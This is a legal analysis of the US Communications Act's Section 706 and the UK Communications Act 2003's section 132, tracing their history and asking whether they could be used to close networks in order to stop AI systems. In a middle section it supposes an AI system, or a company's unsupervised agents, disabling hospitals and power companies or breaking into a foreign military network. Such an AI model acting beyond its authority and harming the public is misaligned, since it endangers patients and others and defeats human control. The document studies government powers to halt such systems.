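# US and UK powers to shut down communications networks in war or emergency, and their fit for stopping AI systems

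## The two statutes and where they came from

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a statute that lets the government order communications networks closed. The US power is in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, headed "War powers of President", and the UK power is in section 132 of the Communications Act 2003. Neither section mentions artificial intelligence. Congress wrote Section 706 for radio stations, telegraph cables and telephone lines, and Parliament wrote section 132 for a market of private telephone and internet companies.

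A minister can use section 132 in peacetime, on grounds of public safety, public health or national security. The term "wartime power" therefore fits only the American statute, and only loosely, because its radio provisions also cover disasters and other emergencies.

Section 706, as it stands in Title 47 of the U.S. Code, has eight subsections, four of which give powers to the President. During a war, subsection (a) lets him give chosen messages priority on the networks, and subsection (b) lets him use the armed forces against people who obstruct communications by force. Subsections (c) and (d) apply only after he publicly proclaims that a war, a threat of war or an emergency exists. He may then suspend or amend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator. He may also hand a station to a government department to run, with compensation to the owner, or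 shut it and have the equipment removed. The authority to shut a station or facility is called the closing power in this report.

Subsection (c) covers radio communication, which means sending signals through the air. Subsection (d) covers wire communication, which means sending them by wire or cable and, under American law, includes the facilities and services incidental to sending them. The split has historical origins, though it looks arbitrary now that one message may travel by both.

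In Britain, section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003* lets the Secretary of State, a senior minister, give a direction (a binding written order) to Ofcom, the communications regulator, but not to the network company itself. Ofcom must then give the company a direction that suspends or restricts its "entitlement" to provide a network or service, or to make associated facilities available (facilities and services that support a network without being one). The company has this entitlement because anyone in the United Kingdom may run a network without a licence, provided they keep to the general conditions that Ofcom sets, although transmitting by radio usually still requires a licence for the frequencies.

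The American section has two numbers because Congress enacted it as section 606 of the 1934 Act and renumbered it 706 in 1984, but the US Code kept the old number. 47 U.S.C. 606 and Section 706 of the 1934 Act are therefore the same text. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has a different section 706, which requires the FCC to encourage the spread of advanced telecommunications. That section figured in the net neutrality litigation and contains no power to shut anything down. The two are easy to confuse because the 1996 Act is the most extensive amendment to the 1934 Act, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance at the US Justice Department.

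### The American text, 1912 to 1951

The closing power traces back to the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, amateur radio operators along the East Coast caused so much interference that they delayed the relay of the ship's distress signal. Congress responded that August with the Radio Act of 1912, which required a federal licence for most radio transmission.

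On its face, Section 2 of the Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) made the President's power to close radio stations a condition of their licences, not a free-standing power. Every licence had to contain a term under which the President "in time of war or public peril or disaster" could close any radio station and remove its apparatus, or let a government department use it on payment of compensation. The section did not require a proclamation. Wilson (1917) relied on the Act in *Executive Order 2585* when he ordered radio stations taken over or closed on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the war against Germany.

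The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, by Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher and former FCC official, traces Section 706 to those licences. The power does originate there, but most of the current wording of subsection (c) came fifteen years later, in section 6 of the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which gave the power to the President directly. The Act introduced the proclamation, added a threat of war and "other national emergency" to the older list of occasions, and let the President act to preserve American neutrality and suspend the rules that applied to stations. As before, every licence was also subject to government use or control.

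In 1934 Congress created the FCC and put radio, telegraph and telephone under one statute. It moved the 1927 sentence into the new Act as section 606(c) nearly word for word. The main change was that "the licensing authority" became "the Commission".

In the 1934 Act, only the first two subsections of section 606 dealt with wire in wartime. Subsection (a) let the President order a carrier to give certain messages priority. Conaty traces that rule to a provision of transport law that let the Interstate Commerce Commission give some traffic priority in time of war. Subsection (b) let the President send troops to protect a telephone line from people obstructing it. Section 606 gave him the full set of powers over radio, but it did not let him close a telephone line.

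Government lawyers ran into this gap before the country was at war. On 19 June 1941, three weeks after President Roosevelt proclaimed an unlimited national emergency, Assistant Solicitor General Charles Fahy wrote a Justice Department opinion on controlling information leaving the country, *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (1941). Section 606(c) let the President take over radio stations, and in Fahy's view it also let him stop any radio message harmful to national security or foreign policy. He found no comparable emergency power over cables, in the Communications Act or anywhere else.

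But Fahy wrote that the President, as Commander in Chief, could probably control cable messages through the Army or Navy if he thought it essential to protect the armed forces, national security or shipping. There was a precedent in an executive order of April 1917, which set up censorship of cable, telegraph and telephone lines on the authority of the Constitution and the declaration of war. Congress passed specific legislation only afterwards. Fahy still advised a new statute "to put the matter beyond doubt". His opinion is good evidence of a gap in the statutes, but much weaker evidence that the President lacked the power altogether. It is also narrower than the later amendment, because he was considering cable messages leaving the country, not whether a President could shut a domestic telephone exchange.

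On 18 December 1941, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended a bill to extend section 606 to wire communications. Congress had let President Wilson take possession of the telegraph, telephone and cable systems in July 1918, but that authority had lapsed when peace came. The committee wrote that "there is no law which now gives the President such power", meaning the power to control and use wire facilities immediately.

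The committee argued that wire and radio circuits often joined to form a single route and could substitute for each other, so controlling one without the other would achieve little. The country also had several thousand independent telephone companies, and firms in other industries owned thousands of miles of wire. Negotiating a contract with each owner would take time the government might not have. The committee was confident that the large companies would cooperate, but it wanted the President to be able to act without their consent.

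The committee also wrote that no agency planned to take over and run communications in general, and that the bill was for "particular instances" in which the needs of war demanded immediate action. This bears on how the statute is read today, because the enacted words, "any facility or station for wire communication", contain no limit on number or scale. The committee had in mind something closer to the seizure or closure of particular lines and stations than a nationwide shutdown.

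The U.S. Congress (1942) passed the amendment on wire, which became law on 26 January 1942 as subsection (d). The committee had described it as "in substance the same power" that the President already had over radio, but it is somewhat narrower. The wire power requires a war or a threat of war, and it ends six months after the war or threat is over, or sooner if both houses of Congress so resolve. The radio power has neither limit. Congress also added a safeguard that was not in the committee's draft, subsection (g), which bars the President from changing FCC rules in any way that the FCC could not lawfully do itself. By 6 March 1942, Roosevelt (1942) had cited the new wire subsection in an order.

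In July 1947 Congress provided that, for the purposes of section 606, the declared wars and the emergencies Roosevelt had proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 were to be treated as ending on 25 July of that year. It did not repeal subsection (d), the wire power created because of the war, so any President can still use it by issuing a new proclamation on the required grounds.

The last major change to the text came from a concern that enemy bombers could navigate by radio signals. An aircraft or missile can steer by the signal of a known transmitter, and in early 1951, during the Korean War, the Defense Department asked for authority over anything an attacker might home in on. The existing power to close radio stations did not cover other equipment that emitted radio waves. *Emergency control of electromagnetic radiating devices* (1951) records the Senate hearings on a bill "to provide for greater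 security and defense of United States against attack". In June, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) reported that the Act still did not cover devices of this kind that an enemy could navigate by.

*Signal Control* (1951), published in the same magazine in March, reports that manufacturers and broadcasters thought the military's request too broad. David Smith of the electronics firm Philco, who spoke for the radio and television makers, proposed covering only devices whose radiation carried more than half a mile. The committee also considered limits of five, ten and even fifty miles. Justin Miller, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, wanted the government to compensate owners whose equipment it closed as well as those whose equipment it used. He also asked Congress to make clear that the President needed a proclamation before acting to preserve neutrality.

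The U.S. Congress (1951) enacted the final version on 24 October as Public Law 200. It let the President close any device that emitted radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles (10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz in present units) if the device was "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The law included neither of Miller's requests. Congress did add criminal penalties, which the section had lacked. The maximum for an ordinary offence was $1,000 and a year in prison for an individual, and $5,000 for a company. The bill had originally proposed $10,000 and five years for individuals, and $50,000 for companies.

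The 1951 Act also let the President use the radio power only if he judged it necessary for national security or defence, a condition that had applied to the wire power since 1942. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's summary of the Communications Act wrongly presents this judgement as an alternative to the proclamation. In the enacted sentence, the words "if he deems it necessary" add a further requirement to the proclamation.

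### The British text, 1984 to 2003

Section 132 has a shorter history, which begins with the Telecommunications Act 1984, the statute that opened the way to the privatisation of British Telecom. That Act made it an offence to run a telecommunications system without a licence. Section 94 gave ministers a separate power to issue directions to operators in the interests of national security or relations with a foreign government. A minister could require an operator to do or not do a particular thing, and could keep the direction secret.

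European law then removed the licences. The EU's Authorisation Directive of 2002 required member states to let companies provide networks and services under a general authorisation, without needing an individual decision first. A state could prevent a company from doing so only on the EC Treaty's grounds of public policy, public security or public health. The United Kingdom, then a member, implemented the directive through the Communications Act 2003.

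This probably explains why section 132 refers to an entitlement. Once companies no longer held licences, a government that wanted to shut a network had no licence to revoke, so it had to suspend the company's general freedom to provide the network instead. The grounds in section 132 are close to the treaty's. The dates also fit, since the section first came into force, for limited purposes, on 25 July 2003, the day member states had to start applying the directive. It came fully into force on 29 December 2003, when Ofcom took over from the older regulators.

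Section 132 is thus better seen as a separate power than as a successor to section 94. Both refer to "national security" but have little else in common. Section 94 could compel almost any conduct and could be used in secret, while section 132 operates through a regulator and can only suspend or restrict the right to operate. Ministers had both powers for more than a decade, until the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 repealed section 94 and replaced it with other national security powers. The official text of section 132, revised to May 2026, records no amendment since 2003.

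### Why the statutes come up in discussions of AI

Lawyers were arguing about Section 706 as an internet "kill switch" well before anyone proposed using it on AI. Conaty links that debate to the cybersecurity bills that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010 and to Egypt's shutdown of the internet during the 2011 protests. His concern, though, is subsection (a), the power to give some communications priority, which he thinks a President could misuse to slow hostile platforms or the data centres behind them. He is writing about free speech and does not discuss AI, but the legal mechanism he describes is much the same as the one that would be used on AI.

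An AI model runs on computers in data centres, often as many copies at once, and reaches the outside world largely through networks. As of October 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is known to have a statute in force made for stopping one. Amendments proposed in the United Kingdom this year would let a minister, as a last resort, order data centres or AI systems shut down in an emergency. For now, the closest power either government has is over the networks that AI systems use.

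## What must be true before the powers can be used

Each power has a trigger, a condition the law requires before anyone can use it. The American wording in the table comes from the US Code's *War powers of President* (2010). A copy from the present Congress, the US Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, has the same triggers. The British wording comes from the *Communications Act 2003*.

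| Power | What must exist | Proclamation first? | What the decider must conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 706(a): priority for chosen messages | "a war in which the United States is engaged" | No | The President "finds it necessary for the national defense and security" |
| 706(b): armed protection of communications | "any war in which the United States is engaged" | No | In the President's judgment, "the public interest requires" it |
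| 706(c): closing or taking over radio | "war or a threat of war"; a "state of public peril or disaster"; some "other national emergency"; or a need to preserve US neutrality | Yes, except perhaps for neutrality | The President "deems it necessary" for national security or defence |
| 706(d): closing or taking over wire | "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | Yes | The President "deems it necessary" for national security and defence |
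| Section 132: suspending or restricting a provider | "any threat to public safety or public health", or a national security interest | No | The Secretary of State has "reasonable grounds for believing" that the step is necessary |

The main consequence is that a President can close a radio station after proclaiming a disaster or a national emergency, but can close a telephone exchange or a cable only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the FCC, pointed out this difference in a January 2020 speech, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. She added that the law does not require the President to give Congress advance notice.

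The radio power is a little narrower than its list of triggers alone would make it, because the President must also judge that using the power is necessary for national security or defence. A flood by itself is therefore not enough to close a station. But the judgement is the President's own, and he could easily regard a serious disaster as a matter of national security.

The narrower trigger for wire reflects when Congress considered it, in December 1941. That month the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce justified the bill by "wartime needs". It took the clause that lets Congress end the power early from the Lend-Lease Act and the First War Powers Act, both of which Congress had passed that year to deal with the war. The committee's report does not discuss closing telephone lines in a peacetime disaster.

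Modern accounts sometimes miss the difference between the radio and wire powers. In JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed*, the telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce writes that a President can invoke Section 706 whenever there is a "purported" national emergency. Joyce is thinking mainly of mobile networks, and he is right about the radio power but wrong about wire. West (2021), a US Army lawyer then at Cyber Command, is more careful. She points out in *Building Cyber Walls* that most cyber-attacks will probably not amount to a state or threat of war, and she would look to subsection (c) for authority in an emergency short of that.

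### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under subsections (c) and (d), the President proclaims that the required state of affairs exists and "deems" the closure necessary. The statute does not specify what evidence he must collect or whom he must consult, and he does not have to publish his reasons. He must actually think the closure necessary, but the text does not require that opinion to be reasonable. In practice the proclamation is the only proof the section requires, although a court may still review it.

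*Myth v Reality* (2011), a paper supporting a Senate cybersecurity bill, called this "nearly unchecked authority". According to West, the bill would have let the President declare a cyber emergency for thirty days, with extensions up to 120. Critics had said it would create an internet kill switch, and its supporters replied that it would restrain a power the President already had. They therefore had a reason to describe the existing law as broadly as they could. Their description is still fair with regard to evidence, because the statute requires almost none.

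Subsections (a) and (b) are stricter in one respect, because a war must be under way and a proclamation that war is likely would not be enough. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, treats the war and the President's finding of necessity as separate conditions for subsection (a). The text does not define when a war counts as continuing, and Conaty, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, found no case law on this. He reads the Supreme Court's 1919 decision in *Dakota Central* as leaving the President wide authority to define "war".

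The British test is stricter about evidence. The Secretary of State must believe that the direction is necessary, on grounds that a reasonable person would accept. He needs facts, such as records from an affected network or an assessment by the security services, and suspicion alone would not be enough. But he does not have to prove that an attack has happened or will happen. Necessity is hard to establish if a milder step would protect the public equally well.

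Section 132, however, covers "any" threat to public safety or public health, and does not require the threat to be grave or imminent. It appears in the *Communications Act 2003* under the heading "Powers to deal with emergencies", but the test does not include the word "emergency".

The government has described a higher threshold than the text contains. After Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, whose minister then held the power, said that using it would take "a very serious threat", "something like a major cyber attack". Harding reported the statement in *Could the UK Government shut down the web?*. It shows how one department intended to use the power fifteen years ago, but it does not bind a minister today. The department also said that any decision would have to comply with public law and the Human Rights Act. Those requirements are legally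 binding, so a minister should expect to defend a closure as proportionate to the danger.

### What the National Emergencies Act adds

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended most of the powers that the executive still held under old declarations of emergency and set out a procedure for new declarations. *Applicability of the National Emergencies Act to Statutes* (2016), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law, describes how the Act works.

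The President must declare a national emergency, send the declaration to Congress and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under the US Code, he must also name the statutes under which he or his officials propose to act, either in the declaration or in a later executive order. Until he does, they cannot use the emergency powers in those statutes. While the emergency lasts, the government must send Congress its significant orders and report what it has spent. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President gives notice that it will continue, and either he or Congress can end it sooner. When it ends, the powers that depend on it stop, with a few exceptions.

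The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2020) calls these requirements "procedural formalities", which is about right, because the 1976 Act governs how a President declares an emergency but does not define one. Yet the Brennan Center has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when a President declares an emergency.

The President must name the statutes he intends to use, so declaring an emergency on one subject does not automatically make Section 706 available. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), published on 26 August, opens by citing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Presidents use mainly for sanctions and trade controls. To close a radio station under that emergency, the President would also have to name Section 706.

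A President may be able to invoke Section 706(c) without declaring a new emergency. West describes two existing declarations about cyberspace. President Obama declared an emergency in 2015, after North Korea hacked Sony Pictures, to deal with "malicious cyber-enabled activities", and President Trump declared another in 2019 over foreign telecommunications equipment that he considered a security risk. If either emergency is still in force, a later order could in principle add Section 706(c) to the statutes it relies on. An opponent would object that subsection (c) requires a proclamation, whereas both Presidents acted by executive order. That objection is mostly about form, and a President could meet it by issuing a proclamation in the same words.

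None of this would give the President the power over wire. Subsection (d) requires a proclamation that there is a state or threat of war, which is a different finding from a national emergency. He would therefore have to proclaim a threat of war separately, or at least state it expressly in a wider proclamation.

The law is unsettled on whether the President must also follow the 1976 Act when he proclaims a threat of war. In 1978 and 1982 the Office of Legal Counsel gave conflicting advice about statutes that grant powers in a "national emergency" without expressly calling for a declaration. In 2016 it concluded that the Act applies to such statutes unless Congress has exempted them. That reasoning clearly covers the emergency part of subsection (c). But the office added in a footnote that it was not addressing other kinds of statute, and subsection (d) does not use the words "national emergency".

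How long the power lasts without further action depends on whether the 1976 Act applies. If it does, the President must renew the emergency every year. If it does not, only the six-month limit and Congress's right to end the power early would apply. A cautious administration could avoid this uncertainty by issuing a single document that proclaims a threat of war, declares a national emergency and names Section 706.

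A vote in Congress for military action would not replace the President's proclamation, which subsection (d) requires even after a formal declaration of war. Elsea and Grimmett (2006), in *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, explain that a formal declaration automatically activates many standby powers, while an authorisation to use force appears to activate none.

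### How far "war" and "emergency" can stretch

Joyce objects that the Communications Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that could constrain a President. He suggests that Congress saw no need for a definition in 1934, before politicians spoke of wars on drugs, poverty and terror. Conaty makes the same criticism and notes that the FCC's rules don't solve the problem, because they define a "wartime emergency" as an event that allows the President to use Section 706. He wants Congress to tie the word "war" to the War Powers Resolution, which limits a President's freedom to commit forces to combat.

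Some of the statutory terms are undefined, but an undefined word still has an ordinary meaning and a context. The ordinary meaning of "emergency" is loose. In the *Bendix Aviation* case, which Conaty cites, a court accepted "the increasing menace of the forces of communist aggression" as the basis of the national emergency that President Truman proclaimed during the Korean War. It would be surprising if a serious attack by an AI system did not qualify.

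The 1976 Act gives the President the power to declare a national emergency. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reports a Senate speech in which Sanders used the phrase to press Congress to act, but the speech had no effect under the Act.

"War" has clearer central cases. Elsea and Grimmett count eleven formal US declarations of war, across five wars, the last in June 1942. Some statutes require only a state of war, which can exist without a declaration, so their application to undeclared conflicts is open to argument. It is much less clear whether that argument could extend to a conflict in which nobody can identify a hostile government or any human enemy.

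### Can an AI system create a "threat of war"?

Suppose that an AI system begins to disable hospitals and power companies in the United States through the internet, and that no government has ordered it to. The attack might come from a system running on a server in another country, or from an American company's own agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision) running on the company's machines. In either case, the President would have to proclaim a "threat of war involving the United States" before closing wire facilities.

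The President could begin by pointing out that subsection (d) does not require the enemy to be a foreign government, or require an identified enemy at all. Congress has approved the use of force against people who were not acting for a state. Elsea and Grimmett's list includes the piracy laws of 1819 to 1823 and the 2001 authorisation against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The President might argue that if a small group of terrorists can be an enemy, so can a machine that does comparable damage.

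Some recent practice supports him. Conaty notes that the Trump administration has treated a Venezuelan gang as part of a wartime invasion in order to deport its members, and has applied terrorism laws to Mexican drug cartels. In a June 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee, Senator Joseph Lieberman said that a President could "arguably" use Section 706 in an "actual or impending attack". He did not say who the attacker had to be. But Lieberman was defending the same cybersecurity bill, and an impending attack is not necessarily a threat of war.

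A better argument is that a threat of war exists when a war may follow, and an AI system could cause a war without being a party to it. If the attack came from a foreign server, the government might not know for days whether a state was responsible. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* (2009) observed that the cyber threat "lacks clearly delineated boundaries". The United States might blame the country that hosted the server, or that country might refuse to disconnect it. If either government then prepared to use force, the President could truthfully proclaim a threat of war, even if the system had acted alone.

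The same argument could apply to the domestic company if, for example, its agents broke into a foreign army's command network and the foreign government threatened to retaliate. The danger would then involve two states, although it began in an American data centre. The argument would not apply if the agents attacked only American hospitals.

The case against starts from ordinary usage. All eleven declarations of war were against foreign nations. Pirates and terrorists stretch the idea, but they are people with their own purposes, who can surrender or agree to a truce. Authorising force against them is also legally different from declaring war, and Elsea and Grimmett's point about standby powers shows that the difference has consequences.

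Even a cyber-attack by a state may not count as an act of war. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) quoted the historian Allan Lichtman, who thought that Russia's interference in the American election amounted to "acts of war", but West thinks few cyber-attacks will reach that level. If lawyers can dispute the label when a rival state is responsible, it is even harder to apply when no state is involved.

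The structure of Section 706 is a more serious obstacle. In subsection (c), Congress listed "threat of war" alongside public peril, disaster and other national emergencies. If every grave danger were a threat of war, those additional terms would be redundant. In subsection (d), which it added in 1942 to cover wire communications, Congress listed only war and threat of war. A President who called any catastrophic software failure a threat of war would be reading into subsection (d) the peacetime emergencies that Congress left out.

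This objection is especially strong in the case of the domestic company. An attack by its agents on American targets looks like a crime if someone intended it, and like negligence or a product failure if no one did. The current President took a similar line in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. He called fears that a superintelligent AI might threaten human existence a hoax and said that the existing "Criminal and Civil Justice System" could deal with bad uses of the technology. He was arguing against restrictions on the industry, not interpreting Section 706, and he could change his mind during an attack. But his view of the danger matters in practice because no one else can issue the proclamation.

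On the better reading, an AI system can create a threat of war by bringing the United States close to armed conflict with another state, but not merely by doing great damage. An attack from a foreign server could do this if the United States suspected the host country or demanded its help without success. An attack by a domestic company's AI agents would generally need a foreign victim. The President could probably declare a national emergency in all these cases, but under Section 706 that would make only the radio power available.

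A President might proclaim a threat of war anyway. Rosenworcel thought a President could shut down the internet with only an Attorney General's opinion that Section 706 gave him the authority. That is a plausible prediction of how an administration would behave in the first hours of a crisis, but it does not strengthen the legal argument.

### The same facts under section 132

If the hospitals and power companies were British, the minister would not have to decide whether there was a war or who was behind the attack, because the test is whether the public is in danger. An attack that disabled hospitals would threaten public safety whether it came from a foreign server or a company in London.

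Serious economic harm is not by itself a ground for using section 132. An AI system that emptied bank accounts but endangered nobody's life or health would not obviously threaten public safety, so the minister would probably have to rely on national security, which the section does not define.

In the hospital attack, the main question would be whether suspending a network was necessary. If a British company's agents were responsible and the company could switch them off at once, the minister would struggle to find reasonable grounds for a suspension. The grounds would be much better if the company had lost control of the agents or refused to act. If the attack came from a foreign server, the minister would have to explain why network operators could not just block its traffic. Section 132 allows either a general suspension or a restriction confined to the affected services, and the restriction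 would be easier to justify.

A minister who relied on public safety as the ground for closing a network would also have to weigh the harm the closure itself would do. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry in the national risk register, warns that if an attack disabled a major telecommunications provider, people left without fixed-line and mobile service could not call 999. An order to close that provider's network would cut off the same calls. The minister would therefore need grounds for believing that leaving the network open was more dangerous than closing it.

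The minister could, however, act before anyone was hurt. If engineers found the agents spreading through a hospital's suppliers and had good evidence that the agents were about to disable emergency equipment, that would already be a threat to public safety, and he could consider whether a closure was necessary to stop it. An American President with the same evidence would need a threat of war before he could close a wire facility under Section 706.

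## Which networks, facilities and machines can be closed

Even after a valid proclamation, section 706 lets the President close only certain kinds of equipment. It describes them in terms that Congress chose for the telegraph, the telephone and radio.

### The radio power, phrase by phrase

Subsection (c) of GovInfo's official text, *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, gives the President three powers, which don't all cover the same equipment. One is to suspend or amend the FCC's rules for "any or all stations or devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". This covers almost every electrical device in the country, because anything that runs on electricity emits a little radiation.

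The closing power is much narrower. It covers "any station for radio communication" and, since 1951, any device that can transmit within a wide range of radio frequencies and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The President may also let a government department use or control "any such station or device", meaning only equipment he could have closed.

Popular accounts sometimes treat these powers as one. West quotes a 2019 article in Reason magazine, where Michael Socolow wrote that the White House could take over "everything from your implanted heart device to the blow dryer for your hair". The President could suspend the FCC's rules for a hair dryer but could not close it or take it over, because those powers cover a device only if it could be used for navigation from five miles away.

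The grammar leaves some doubt about whether the five-mile test applies to radio stations as well as to other devices. The better reading is that it applies only to the other devices, so the president can close a radio station whether or not anyone could navigate by it. GovInfo's note on the 1951 amendment suggests that the test applies to both, since it describes a power over radio facilities "of all kinds which might be useful to an enemy for navigational purposes". But presidents had been able to close radio stations without such a test since 1912, at first through a condition in each licence, and in 1951 the Defense Department was asking Congress for more authority.

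West examined the 1951 hearings to find out what Congress meant by "device". The original bill covered any device in the frequency range that "might assist any foreign country in an attack upon the United States". Major General Francis Ankenbrandt, the Air Force's director of communications, conceded that most electronic equipment technically met that description. He assured the senators that the military wanted authority only over fixed equipment that aircraft or missiles could home on, not over televisions, police and taxi radios or amateur sets. Curtis Plummer, the FCC's chief engineer, added that low-power mobile sets transmit intermittently, whereas a broadcast station transmits continuously at relatively high power.

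David Smith, speaking for the manufacturers, wanted the assurance written into the law. He warned that the law might otherwise cover an electric razor or an oil heater, although most household devices could be detected only from a few feet away, or perhaps a few hundred. His association then proposed the five-mile limit in a letter, and so did an assistant secretary of the Air Force. West concludes that Congress meant to exempt everyday devices, and that these now include personal computers.

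The President clearly cannot close a server under subsection (c), because the radiation it leaks, though within the frequency range, is far too weak to guide anything from five miles away. He could suspend the FCC's limits on the interference servers cause, but the servers would keep working. He also could not easily rewrite those limits to switch servers off. Subsection (g) allows him to make only amendments that the FCC could lawfully make, and the FCC regulates ordinary electronics to prevent radio interference, not to control what computers do.

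A phone mast sends and receives messages by radio, so it is a station for radio communication and the President can close it. West does not try to settle whether masts and satellites emit signals that a missile could home on, but that matters only if the five-mile test applies to stations.

Closing a whole mobile network is more contentious. Joyce, in JURIST, believes that the President could shut down "all licensed mobile radio networks". West, however, cites Opderbeck's research into the drafting of the 1934 Act, which found that Congress used "stations" rather than "systems" in subsection (c) because "systems" seemed to give the President too much authority to shut down entire telephone and radio systems.

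The present wording gives that argument a little support, since the President may suspend the rules for "any or all" stations but may close only "any" station. However, "any station" does not limit the number of stations, and a President could list every mast that an operator owns. The history would help an operator more if the order closed the whole network without naming stations.

A Wi-Fi router is harder to classify. Its signal fades within a building or a garden, so it fails the five-mile test. But it sends messages by radio, so on a literal reading it is a station for radio communication, as is every mobile phone. A court that gave weight to the 1951 testimony would probably reject that reading, because it would give the President power over the household equipment that the senators wanted to protect.

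The President might also be able to restrict Wi-Fi indirectly. People can use Wi-Fi without a licence only because the FCC's rules permit it, and the President can suspend the rules for any device that emits radiation. Suspending that permission might make it unlawful to switch on a router, without formally closing anything. The router's owner would have a good argument that this makes the five-mile limit pointless, but the text does not expressly rule this out.

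The ground end of a satellite link, whether a large dish or a small rooftop terminal, is also a radio station. The President could close it even if the satellite belonged to a foreign company and was beyond his authority.

### The Institute for Law and AI's assessment

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, considers whether the US government could oversee advanced AI without new legislation. Oversight here means tracking and licensing AI hardware, and licensing the creation and release of the most capable models. The memorandum puts Section 706(c) among the "somewhat less promising" authorities, behind the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law.

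The Institute accepts that "device" could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centres on which companies build and run AI. It rates the power as unlikely to be used because it is unclear whether the courts would apply it to AI systems, and because it has never been used this way.

The memorandum's reading of the statute is, if anything, too broad. It suggests that the President might close computers "used to run AI systems capable of aiding navigation", but subsection (c) requires the device emitting the radiation to be suitable as a navigational aid. A model that could plot a missile's course would aid navigation by supplying information. West makes this distinction about mobile phones, arguing that an enemy might well use a phone's location data but that such data is not radiation. On that view, a server fails the test however good its navigation software is.

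The low ranking also reflects the Institute's focus on a permanent licensing scheme, which would need much more statutory authority than a single closure during an emergency. The memorandum covers only subsection (c), although the power over wire communications in subsection (d) fits a data centre's connections much better.

### Whether the wire power covers the internet

Subsection (d) lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. It has no frequency range or five-mile test, so its scope depends on what counts as wire communication.

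Section 3 of the Communications Act, codified at 47 U.S.C. 153, defines wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection between the points of origin and reception. The definition also covers the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission", including the receipt, forwarding and delivery of messages.

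An optical fibre does the same job as a cable, and internet traffic consists of signals. Routers and internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, forward those signals. Read literally, subsection (d) therefore covers most of the internet's physical network on land and the American end of undersea cables. It fits the machines at either end of a transmission less well, because the transmission takes place between them. When a laptop requests a web page, for example, the laptop and the server are the points of origin and reception.

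West disagrees that Section 706 covers the internet. Her simplest argument is that Congress legislated decades before the internet existed and cannot have had it in mind. But courts routinely apply general statutory language to later inventions, and West acknowledges that some witnesses in 1951 anticipated new technology.

She also argues that Congress effectively excluded the internet when it kept "systems" and everyday devices out of subsection (c), because the internet consists of personal devices joined by a network system. This is persuasive about laptops and phones, but less so about the equipment in between, because the President would not need power over a "system" to close a particular mast or exchange. The argument also relies on the history of the radio power, while most internet traffic travels by fibre for most of its journey.

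A company would probably lose if it fought a closure order by arguing that the internet is not wire communication. The Communications Act of 1934 defines wire communication to include writing and signals of all kinds, as it had to in order to cover the telegraph. West, who deals with the wire power mainly in a footnote, writes that Congress has long distinguished wire communications from electronic communications, and that the internet is electronic and so falls outside the 1934 Act. She cites the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which does make that distinction, but only under its own definition, which requires a wire communication to carry the human voice.

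Her most substantial argument concerns the FCC. In decisions known as the Computer Inquiries, the FCC distinguished basic transmission from "enhanced services", in which computers process a customer's information, and left enhanced services unregulated. Congress kept the distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, using the terms "telecommunications service" and "information service". It also declared a policy of preserving a free market for the internet, "unfettered" by federal or state regulation.

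In 2005 the Supreme Court let the FCC treat internet access as an information service. The FCC dropped that classification in 2015 and restored it in 2018. West infers from this history that Congress wanted the government to leave the internet alone, and that a President who shut it down would therefore be acting against Congress's will, where his authority is weakest.

Opderbeck also links the FCC's jurisdiction to the President's powers, but reasons in the opposite direction. In 2013, when the FCC was claiming wide jurisdiction over the internet to enforce net neutrality, he warned that the claim "might also imply a vast executive power" in wars and emergencies. He thought campaigners who wanted the FCC to keep the internet open might have given the President a kill switch that they would have opposed. He considered the matter unsettled and wanted Congress to define and limit the power,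 taking account of which layer of the network an order would affect and what kind of measure it would impose. West says most scholars conclude rather hastily that the President can shut the internet down, and cites Opderbeck as an exception.

Both arguments are persuasive about the power to suspend rules. If the FCC has few rules for internet providers, the President has few to suspend, and subsection (g) limits what he can put in their place. The power to close facilities does not depend on the FCC in the same way. Subsection (d) requires a facility for wire communication, and a fibre-optic cable is one regardless of how, or whether, the FCC regulates its owner. Opderbeck himself analyses the parts of Section 706 that relate to existing FCC rules separately from those that do not necessarily relate to them.

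A policy against regulating the internet market does not amount to a decision to give up a war power, and Congress left Section 706 unchanged when it amended much of the Communications Act in 1996. A court might hesitate to let a President use a 1942 amendment to shut down most of modern commerce, and the House committee's reference to "particular instances" would give it a reason to hesitate. This supports reading the power narrowly when an order is very large, but it is a much weaker reason to conclude that one fibre link falls outside the subsection.

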